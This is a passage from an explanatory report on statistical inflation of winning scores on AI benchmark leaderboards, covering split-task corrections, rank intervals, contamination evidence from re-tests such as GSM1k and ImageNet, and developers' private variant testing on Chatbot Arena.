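4. Subtract the second score from the first to get the error before correction, then subtract the correction to get the error left over.

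The second half of the tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score, as sample splitting did in the simulations. Each ranking uses only half the tasks, so its errors are about 40% larger than the full leaderboard's.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the mean error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. For second to fifth place, it removed about half the error. Xu and colleagues averaged the errors within each benchmark and took the absolute value of each average, so that an overcorrection on one benchmark could not cancel an undercorrection on another. This table gives the winner's results, in percentage points, for eight of the benchmarks.

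| Benchmark | Tasks before splitting | Error before correction | Correction | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 7.83 | 4.61 | 3.22 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 4.58 | 3.05 | 1.53 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 4.35 | 5.94 | −1.59 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 2.62 | 2.39 | 0.23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.96 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| LiveBench, all categories | 318 | 0.24 | 0.85 | −0.61 |
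| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 0.22 | 0.63 | −0.41 |
| WildBench | 988 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The correction brought the average error closer to zero on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. It moved the error further from zero on Tau2 Telecom and on LiveBench as a whole, where it was already small.

The first three benchmarks in the table account for more than 60% of the remaining error. On the other 11, the mean error fell from 1.51 to 0.35 points. LiveBench instruction following compared 81 systems on only 25 tasks in each half, and the correction was 3.22 points too small. Each draw used 18 of those 25 tasks, a much larger share than 268 out of 500, so the method was closer to the standard bootstrap, which tends to correct too little. But on Tau2 Airline, which has the same number of tasks, the correction was 1.59 points too large.

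Some of these failures may come from noise in the test itself, because all 200 splits reuse the same tasks. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the error measured by splitting had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across sets of 472 tasks. If this noise grows in the usual way as the number of tasks falls, it would be about 2 points on a 50-task benchmark. Even a perfect correction would then often miss by a point or two. The published standard error for LiveBench instruction following, 0.53 points, covers only the random choice of splits.

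### Adjustments on full leaderboards

Xu and colleagues also applied the correction to each complete leaderboard. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench instruction following, and it exceeded 1 point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks. The last column of this table shows how many systems are in the leading tier, which the benchmark's tasks cannot reliably rank.

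| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjustment, in points | Systems in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
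| LiveBench, all categories | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustments are largest on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, as theory predicts, but they do not depend only on the number of tasks. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom both have 114 tasks and 7 systems, yet the adjustment is 12 times as large on Retail. Telecom's leader came first in 94% of the redrawn rankings, so luck rarely decided the winner. Its score is also close to the maximum, which limits its standard error to about 1.2 points, compared with up to 3.4 for the leader on Retail.

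On 6 of the 14 benchmarks, the top ten systems (or all of them, if there were fewer than ten) scored within three standard errors of each other. Luck alone would produce about that range among ten equally good systems.

The winner can be unclear even when the adjustment is small. Luck adds little to the top score on WildBench because the benchmark has many tasks and its judge gives marks from 1 to 10, which probably vary less than passes and fails. But the leader's advantage is also small, and two systems share the top tier.

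The adjustment also depends on how independent the tasks are. Tau2 Telecom's tasks fall into three categories of customer problem. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between results within each category, the adjustment grew from 0.18 to 1.05 points, and the leader's share of first places fell from 94% to about 75%. Three categories are too few for a precise estimate, but the leader's position on Telecom may be less secure than it first appears.

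### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified in the most detail, as it stood on 27 February 2026, when it ranked 173 systems on 500 tasks from 12 software projects. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus with different scaffolds. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, but tied systems get the average of the adjustments for the places they share.

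When Xu and colleagues redrew the tasks 5,000 times, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the rankings. The third-placed system, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each system a rank interval covering at least the middle 80% of its positions in these rankings. The intervals for the two leaders ran from 1st to 6th.

They formed the leading tier by going down the leaderboard and adding systems as long as all the intervals shared at least one position. The tier had 13 systems, whose intervals all included 6th place.

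The size of the tier depends on the method. It grew to 24 systems with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlated results within each software project, it shrank to 4, although the score adjustment hardly changed. The tier may have shrunk partly because the usual intervals come from draws of 268 tasks, which are about 37% noisier than the full benchmark, while the check by project kept the noise level of all 500 tasks. Either way, the audit gives no good reason to single out one of the two leaders as the best system.

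Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached a similar result by comparing all 45 pairs among the top ten systems. Huang counted a pair as settled only if the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero and the gap was at least 2 points. Only five pairs met this standard under every mix of tasks. One more met it under some mixes but not others, and the other 39 were unresolved. When the intervals were widened to cover all 45 gaps at once, no pair was settled.

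The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and 7 of the 13 rises were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation estimated for the current leaders. Xu and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a new state of the art should lead by more than the estimated inflation. This requirement is lenient, since two systems with typical shared luck need a gap of about 3.5 points on 500 tasks to differ significantly. But a small rise may still reflect progress, because the previous record probably included good luck too, and several small improvements can add up.

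OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified when Xu and colleagues took their snapshot. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because of the design problems and contamination described earlier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as retired and argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks.

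The split-task test cannot detect such flaws, because both halves share them. Suppose a system saw many of the answers in training, and this adds 5 points to its score. It gains about 5 points on each half, so the inflation cancels when one half's score is subtracted from the other's. The same happens if an AI judge favours a system's style. Xu and colleagues also balanced the software projects between the halves, so the test does not show how a winner would do on an unfamiliar project.

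Newer software benchmarks still have the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Pro, Xu and colleagues lowered the top score from 44.3% to 43.4% and put 4 of the 14 systems in the leading tier. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models five times each on 100 tasks written by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, not a significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 was a distant third at 46.5%. A buyer could reasonably use these results to narrow the choice to two models, but not to choose between them on performance.

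### From one winner to a set of plausible winners

A benchmark that cannot identify the best system can still rule out many others. A method called multiple comparisons with the best produces a set of plausible winners. It excludes a system only if another beats it by more than luck could easily explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A 95% set contains the best system at least 95% of the time.

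*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this method on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. When the researchers redrew the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The 95% sets contained the best model as often as they should, but they held 8 to 35 models.

Picking the wrong one of thirty nearly equal models harms a buyer very little, just as with two close systems. A large set is therefore most useful for showing that a buyer can choose on price, speed or ease of use, as long as the differences within the set are too small to matter to that buyer.

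Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the data did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even before adjusting for selection. Adjacent models on a long list usually have very similar scores, so this is weak evidence about models ranked far apart.

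Rankings based on votes can also depend on a very small share of the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena (three in 100,000) can change the leader. Their method searches for influential votes, so the result does not mean that removing the same share at random would be likely to change the leader.

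### What rank intervals guarantee

A set of plausible winners concerns only first place, while a rank interval gives the range of places that a system might truly hold. The usual method tests every pair of systems. If there are M systems, the interval for one of them is:

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems that are significantly better

worst possible rank = M − number of systems that are significantly worse

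For example, if two of ten systems are significantly better than system A and five are significantly worse, A's true rank is between 3rd and 5th. Several kinds of interval look alike on a leaderboard but come with different guarantees.

| Type of interval | What a 95% guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Marginal | The true rank of one system chosen before seeing the results |
| Simultaneous | The true ranks of all the systems at once |
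| Prediction | The rank of one system, chosen in advance, on a new subject or dataset |
| Anytime-valid | The true ranks of all the systems at once, however often anyone checks the results |

A buyer who looks up the interval for the top-ranked system needs a simultaneous interval, because the results determined which system to look up. If ten systems each have a marginal 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 50%. Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe both types of interval for rankings that vary with the prompt. A marginal interval accounts only for comparisons involving one system, while simultaneous intervals account for every pair and are usually wider.

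The 80% intervals from Xu and colleagues offer none of these guarantees. They summarise how the ranking changed when the tasks were redrawn, and the proof that they identify the right tiers applies only as the number of tasks grows without limit. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found in simulations that bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% when some were. Intervals based on pairwise tests contained them 98% of the time even with ties. Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks partly to cope with ties, so their intervals may do better than the bootstrap in the simulations with ties.

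Every guarantee also depends on what counts as a new test. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the same two researchers ranked 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when the researchers treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. A buyer whose work is in a new subject should rely on the second analysis.

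Prediction intervals are designed for that buyer. Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a system's rank interval on each subject, then discard the most extreme limits. With 39 subjects, for example, they might take the second-lowest lower limit and the second-highest upper limit. If the interval for each subject is correct 95% of the time, the combined interval covers the system's rank on a new subject at least 85% of the time. This assumes that the new subject comes from the same population as the old ones, which may not be true for a company with specialised work.

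#### Checking results before a test is finished

Most rank intervals are valid only if the tester decides on the number of tasks in advance and looks at the results once. But a company may check the results every day and stop when one system seems clearly ahead, and each check is another chance to pick a false winner by luck. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

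Their solution measures the evidence by the money held by an imaginary gambler who bets that system A is better than system B. The gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each task. With a stake of 25%, the money grows by a quarter if only A passes, shrinks by a quarter if only B passes, and otherwise stays the same. If A is not really better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every task without raising the error rate above 5%.

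Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of five gamblers, with stakes from 3% to 50%. In the earlier example, where two systems scored 79% and 77%, A won 45 tasks and B won 35. The five gamblers would finish with an average of about 1.1 units, so the data provide almost no evidence that A is better.

To rank more than two systems, the method considers every possible order, including ties. It rules out an order when the average winnings from bets against it reach 20, and reports only what all the remaining orders have in common. If the tester looks at the results only once, halfway through the test or later, the method settles about as many comparisons as the best conventional one.

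The guarantee requires a fixed list of systems and either randomly ordered tasks from a fixed benchmark or independent tasks from a larger population. A public leaderboard that keeps adding systems does not meet the first condition. When the tasks come from a fixed benchmark, the guarantee covers only the ranking on those tasks, but a buyer usually cares about new ones.

Assumptions about independence can greatly change the results. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) compares ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of the method that assumes the problems are independent settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two rounds of testing. A version without that assumption settled only 24 after 100 rounds, all with gaps of more than 14 points.

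#### Overlapping intervals and equality

When rank intervals overlap, the systems may still differ, but the data are insufficient to order them. Huang makes the same point about the 39 unresolved pairs on SWE-bench Verified. Two systems may differ by 3 points, which could matter a great deal to a buyer, and 500 tasks may still be too few to establish the difference.

To show that two systems are practically equal, a tester has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and show that the true gap is smaller. Suppose that limit is 2 points. With 500 shared tasks and typical correlation, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed value, so it cannot fit between −2 and 2. Even if the two systems had the same score, it would take more than 1,500 tasks to rule out a 2-point difference.

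### Winners of prompt tuning

A company can create its own winner's curse after choosing a model. Many developers use software that writes dozens of prompts, tries them on a set of tasks and keeps the best one. The winning prompt's score on those tasks is inflated in the same way as a leaderboard winner's.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation called SIREN. It takes a finished shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of tasks in two. One half determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other half provides the scores. SIREN then averages the weighted scores over ten splits.

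They tested 11 openly available models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with two tuning programs and four budgets. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each estimate and a reference value they calculated from many more splits of the same data.

| Subject and tuning program | Best prompt, scored on the tasks that selected it | Best prompt from one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
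|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | −0.20 |

Much of the 1 to 3 point difference in the first column comes from how the reference value is calculated, rather than from the winner's curse. The reference value uses SIREN's weights, which hardly favour the best prompt. At the setting in these experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt should beat it even without luck.

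A developer who plans to use only the best prompt should compare the first two columns. Both show the score of a single winning prompt, but the second uses only tasks that played no part in choosing it. The difference of 0.7 to 0.9 points is a better estimate of the winner's curse here. It may be slightly too high, because choosing a prompt on half the tasks gives a somewhat worse winner.

The reporting method can also affect whether tuning seems worthwhile. For mathematics with random search, Zhang and colleagues compared the tuned and default prompts in 44 combinations of model and budget. Scoring the winner on the tasks that selected it agreed with the reference about which prompt was better in 21 cases, and SIREN agreed in 42. For law with DSPy, each method agreed with the reference in 40 cases. These counts again favour SIREN because the reference follows SIREN's rule.

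SIREN's intervals are valid for large numbers of tasks if the shortlist is fixed and the weights change smoothly with the scores. In simulations with closely matched prompts, its 95% intervals covered the true value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. When the method selected a single winner instead, coverage fell to 89.8%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for developers who deploy only the highest-scoring prompt, as most would.

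## Observations: re-tests on new tasks and private testing

Xu and colleagues split a benchmark's tasks at random, so when the top system on one half scored lower on the other, it had probably just been lucky on the first half. Luck may also explain why a top system scores lower on newly written tasks, but the new tasks may be harder, or the system may have seen the old ones in training.

### Separating the causes of a fall

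Each cause of a score change produces a different pattern across a group of systems. Harder tasks lower every score. Contamination inflates the old scores of systems that saw the old tasks, so only their scores fall on new tasks. Regression to the mean lowers high scores and raises low ones, while the group's average stays the same.

Suppose 20 systems take a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 and then take a new version of it. The table shows their average scores on the old tasks and the averages we would expect on the new ones.

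| Group, by old score | Old tasks | New tasks, equally hard | New tasks, 5 points harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| Middle ten | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Bottom five | 60% | 62% | 57% |

If the new scores match the last column, the average of all 20 systems has fallen by 5 points because the new tasks are harder. The top five fell by 7 points and the bottom five by 3, and regression to the mean explains why each group's fall differs from the average by 2 points. Someone who re-tested only the top five would see a fall of 7 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from each cause.

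Suppose one of the top systems falls by 13 points instead of the predicted 7. The extra 6 points could come from contamination, but a single result is weak evidence of it. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a prediction of one system's new score will typically miss by about 4.8 points. If five models from the same developer each fell by about 6 points more than predicted, luck would be a much less likely explanation, because the average of five independent misses is typically only about 2.1 points.

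Contamination is harder to recognise when every system has seen the old tasks, because all the scores then fall on the new tasks, just as they would if the new tasks were harder. To separate these two causes, researchers need test takers who cannot have seen the old tasks, such as people, or models trained before the benchmark was published.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Contests on Kaggle include a built-in re-test. Kaggle splits the test cases into a public and a private part, and entrants submit answers for all of them without knowing which cases are in which part. During the contest, entrants see only their public scores, but the private scores decide the winner. If the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder.

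*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little overfitting, which here means tuning an entry to the public cases in ways that do not help on others. In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores followed each other closely, even though the most popular contest had more than 35,000 submissions.

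The best entries had the most opportunity to benefit from luck or tuning, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% of submissions separately. In one large contest, their public scores were about 1 point too high, and in another they were about 1 point too low. Five contests had larger average differences. One had not divided its cases at random, and the others had small test sets, one with only 90 public cases.

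These results are reassuring about large test sets. The contest whose public scores were 1 point too high had 59,657 public cases and accuracies of around 55%, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points. At the same accuracy, a 500-task benchmark has a standard error about 11 times as large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, and few benchmarks for AI agents are close to that size.

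Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because noise alone can reorder entrants whose scores are very close. Some public leaders have lost first place, however. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants in which the public leader finished eighth. That team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, so overfitting probably contributed to the drop.

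A system can also fall in rank solely because the second test is small. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for search systems with 5,793 public queries. On 45 private queries, the public leader's expected rank was third or fourth, depending on the scoring rule. Sampling error is about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793, and a leader can only stay first or fall. Its expected rank would therefore be below first even if it were the best system.

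### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired people to check the labels using the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, with 2,000 new pictures.

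Every model did worse on the new images, but the order hardly changed. This table gives some of their results.

| Benchmark | Old rank | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 97.1% | 93.0% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 3 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 82.5% | 72.2% | 1 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 |
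| ImageNet | 65 | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 |

In the re-test, ImageNet's leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but their new accuracies were the same to one decimal place. Both had a 95% interval from 71.3% to 73.1%, so the re-test did not establish which was better. A user who had picked the old leader would have lost almost no accuracy.

Luck cannot explain a fall of more than 10 points, since a 95% interval for accuracy on 10,000 images extends at most about 1 point either way. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because researchers had more chances to tune later models to the old images, yet the accuracy of those models fell least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

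Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Regression to the mean would produce a figure below 1, but part of this pattern comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 100%. In log-odds, CIFAR-10's leader fell by 1.06, more than the 0.78 lost by its lowest-ranked model. Regression should have been tiny in any case, because the old ImageNet scores ranged from about 20% to 83% with errors of a fraction of a point, which makes their reliability almost 1.

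Part of the fall may be an instance of Kelley's paradox, with photographs in place of pupils. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-examined a version of the new set that controlled for selection frequency, a measure of how readily people agree that an image fits its label. Because measured frequencies are noisy, a new photograph with the same measured frequency as an old one would tend to be less clear if the new photographs came from a pool with a lower average. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall.

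### New school mathematics problems

GSM8K was once a standard test of school mathematics for language models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on it. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

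The researchers checked the difficulty of the new problems in several ways. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. When other people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets, but this is a weak check because they could solve very few of the problems.

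Luck can explain only a small part of the largest falls. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a fall of 8 points is five standard errors. Regression to the mean would also have affected the highest scorers most, but they hardly fell at all. Contamination is a better explanation, because models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to fall further, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

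A contaminated model can still be useful. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only that model from contamination, and think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

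Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. Regression to the mean would have lowered their scores somewhat, since these models stood out because of their high scores, but the researchers attribute most of the drop to tuning for the benchmark.

An early coding example suggests that contamination can have a large effect. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance of such a split would be about 1 in 185,000. However, the recent problems may have been harder.

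In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) accept that rankings held up well on Kaggle and ImageNet, but they consider leaked test data a bigger problem for models trained on much of the internet. They found detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in every major language model they tested. They work at Kaggle, which has an interest in promoting competitions as the solution. Still, the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested had no comparable way to absorb a test set by accident.

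### Software tasks in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how often the top-scoring systems of 2025 and 2026 would keep their places on new tasks of the same kind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench and a live version of SWE-bench as sources of problems that appeared after a system's training data ended. To separate the three causes, a tester would have to run the same systems on old and new tasks of matched difficulty and publish both sets of scores.

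Repairing an old benchmark does not provide this comparison. In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of a software engineering benchmark. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. The revision also blocks systems from looking up the published solutions online. The best systems now pass up to 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and scores on a harder selection of 51 tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

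A system's score could change between the two versions for several reasons. Clearer instructions make some previously impossible tasks possible, and blocking the internet removes a way to cheat. The ranges alone are not enough to tell whether the leaders changed places. On the harder selection, one task is worth about 2 points, so a single lucky pass could decide first place.

Besides these three reasons, a leader can lose its place because a second benchmark tests different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, but 17 points lower on ExpertCrowd-SWE's new software tasks. That gap is too large to be mostly luck. The index also covers science, factual knowledge and office work, so the two models may have different strengths.

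### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also benefit from luck before a score is public, by testing several versions of a model and releasing only the best. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

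Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names. They counted 27 that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The developers did not have to publish the results of the versions they rejected. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

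Private testing was widespread. In a post for its second anniversary, LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models.

In the text of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points for a developer who tests 20 variants, but in a summary box they report about 100 points for 10 variants. The two figures cannot come from the same assumptions. On average, the highest of 10 normally distributed values is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above it. The variants' ratings would therefore need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the 50-point gain and about 65 to produce the 100-point gain.

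They also ran a real experiment, submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B and two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B.

| Submission | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | Other models between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 1,052 | 1,069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two different versions | 1,059 | 1,097 | 38 | 9 |

The published 95% intervals for the identical copies extend about 20 points either side of their ratings. With that much noise, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary luck, but a developer who published only the higher rating would still have gained four places. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably at least partly real.

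### The operators' reply

Arena replied that the benefit of private testing was much smaller than the simulation suggested. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlapped, and that Singh and colleagues had originally reported the ratings without those intervals. It answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

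Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena simulated identical models instead, so its 11 points are luck alone. A rough calculation supports this figure. For evenly matched models and no ties, the standard error of a rating based on n votes is:

standard error = 800/(ln 10 × √n) ≈ 347/√n

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical models would be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. But some ratings rest on fewer votes. With 1,000, the minimum in Arena's current policy, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high.

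### When the best variant really is better

A developer's variants are rarely identical, so choosing the top-rated one usually selects for quality as well as luck. By Kelley's equation, the share of the rating gain that is real equals the reliability of the ratings among the variants. The table applies this to the top-rated of 27 variants with 1,000 votes each, assuming normal distributions and independent errors.

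| Standard deviation of true ratings | Best rating above the variants' average | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 20 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 40 | 83 | 77 | 6 |

As the real differences between variants grow, the total gain rises but the part due to luck shrinks. The large gains in the simulation by Singh and colleagues are therefore possible if the variants differ a lot, but most of the gain would then be real. Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. A buyer who gets the winning variant would benefit too.

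Private testing can still be unfair to competitors. A developer with one submission cannot search for a better version this way, and Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. They also point out that a developer testing more variants receives more of the site's questions and votes, which it can use for training. When they trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this result does not measure the effect on its own ratings, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 questions.

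The buyer also has to receive the same model that won. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard was an experimental model that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted in April. Willison notes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A variant may truly be better at winning votes without being better at a company's work.

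### Why corrections miss hidden attempts

The correction by Xu and colleagues can re-rank only the systems on the leaderboard. Like shrinkage, it therefore treats the best of 27 privately tested variants as a single attempt.

Yang and Chen explain that nobody can correct for this from published scores, because the number of hidden variants and the correlation between their errors are unknown. The correlation matters because very similar variants share most of their luck, which gives a developer fewer independent chances. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 correlated variants affect the significance threshold as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

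Even a developer's public models give only an uncertain estimate of the correlation. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks. With all questions pooled, the versions' results had a typical correlation of about 0.90. But their leaderboard scores, which gave each benchmark equal weight, had a correlation of only 0.46, because most of the noise came from the smaller benchmark. By the √(1 − r) factor, a correlation of 0.90 would leave about a third of the luck that independent variants have, and 0.46 would leave almost three quarters.

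Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts a developer could have made with a lead still remaining significant. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first-placed model led the model it was compared with by 2.61 standard errors. A single attempt by an equally good model would produce such a lead about 0.45% of the time. Even if we simply add up the chances for each attempt, the total stays just below 5% for 11 attempts. Allowing for plausible correlations between the variants raises the limit to between 13 and 17. If the developer had tested 27 variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, the lead would no longer be significant.

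This calculation is a reason for a buyer to ask how many variants the developer tested, not evidence that the developer tested any hidden ones. The significance of some leads hardly depends on the answer. One lead of 3.01 standard errors, on the newer version of the leaderboard, remained significant with 27 variants under every adjustment Yang and Chen tried. They recommend that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they chose them.

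### Later changes to Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private variants, for example three at a time. Arena did neither. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, with changes from 2025, states that developers may test multiple variants before release. Arena did publish other information, including a list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July.

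Arena also promised in its reply to mark a new model's rating as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends this to every model tested anonymously before release. It calls such ratings "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, but doesn't specify how many. If a model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

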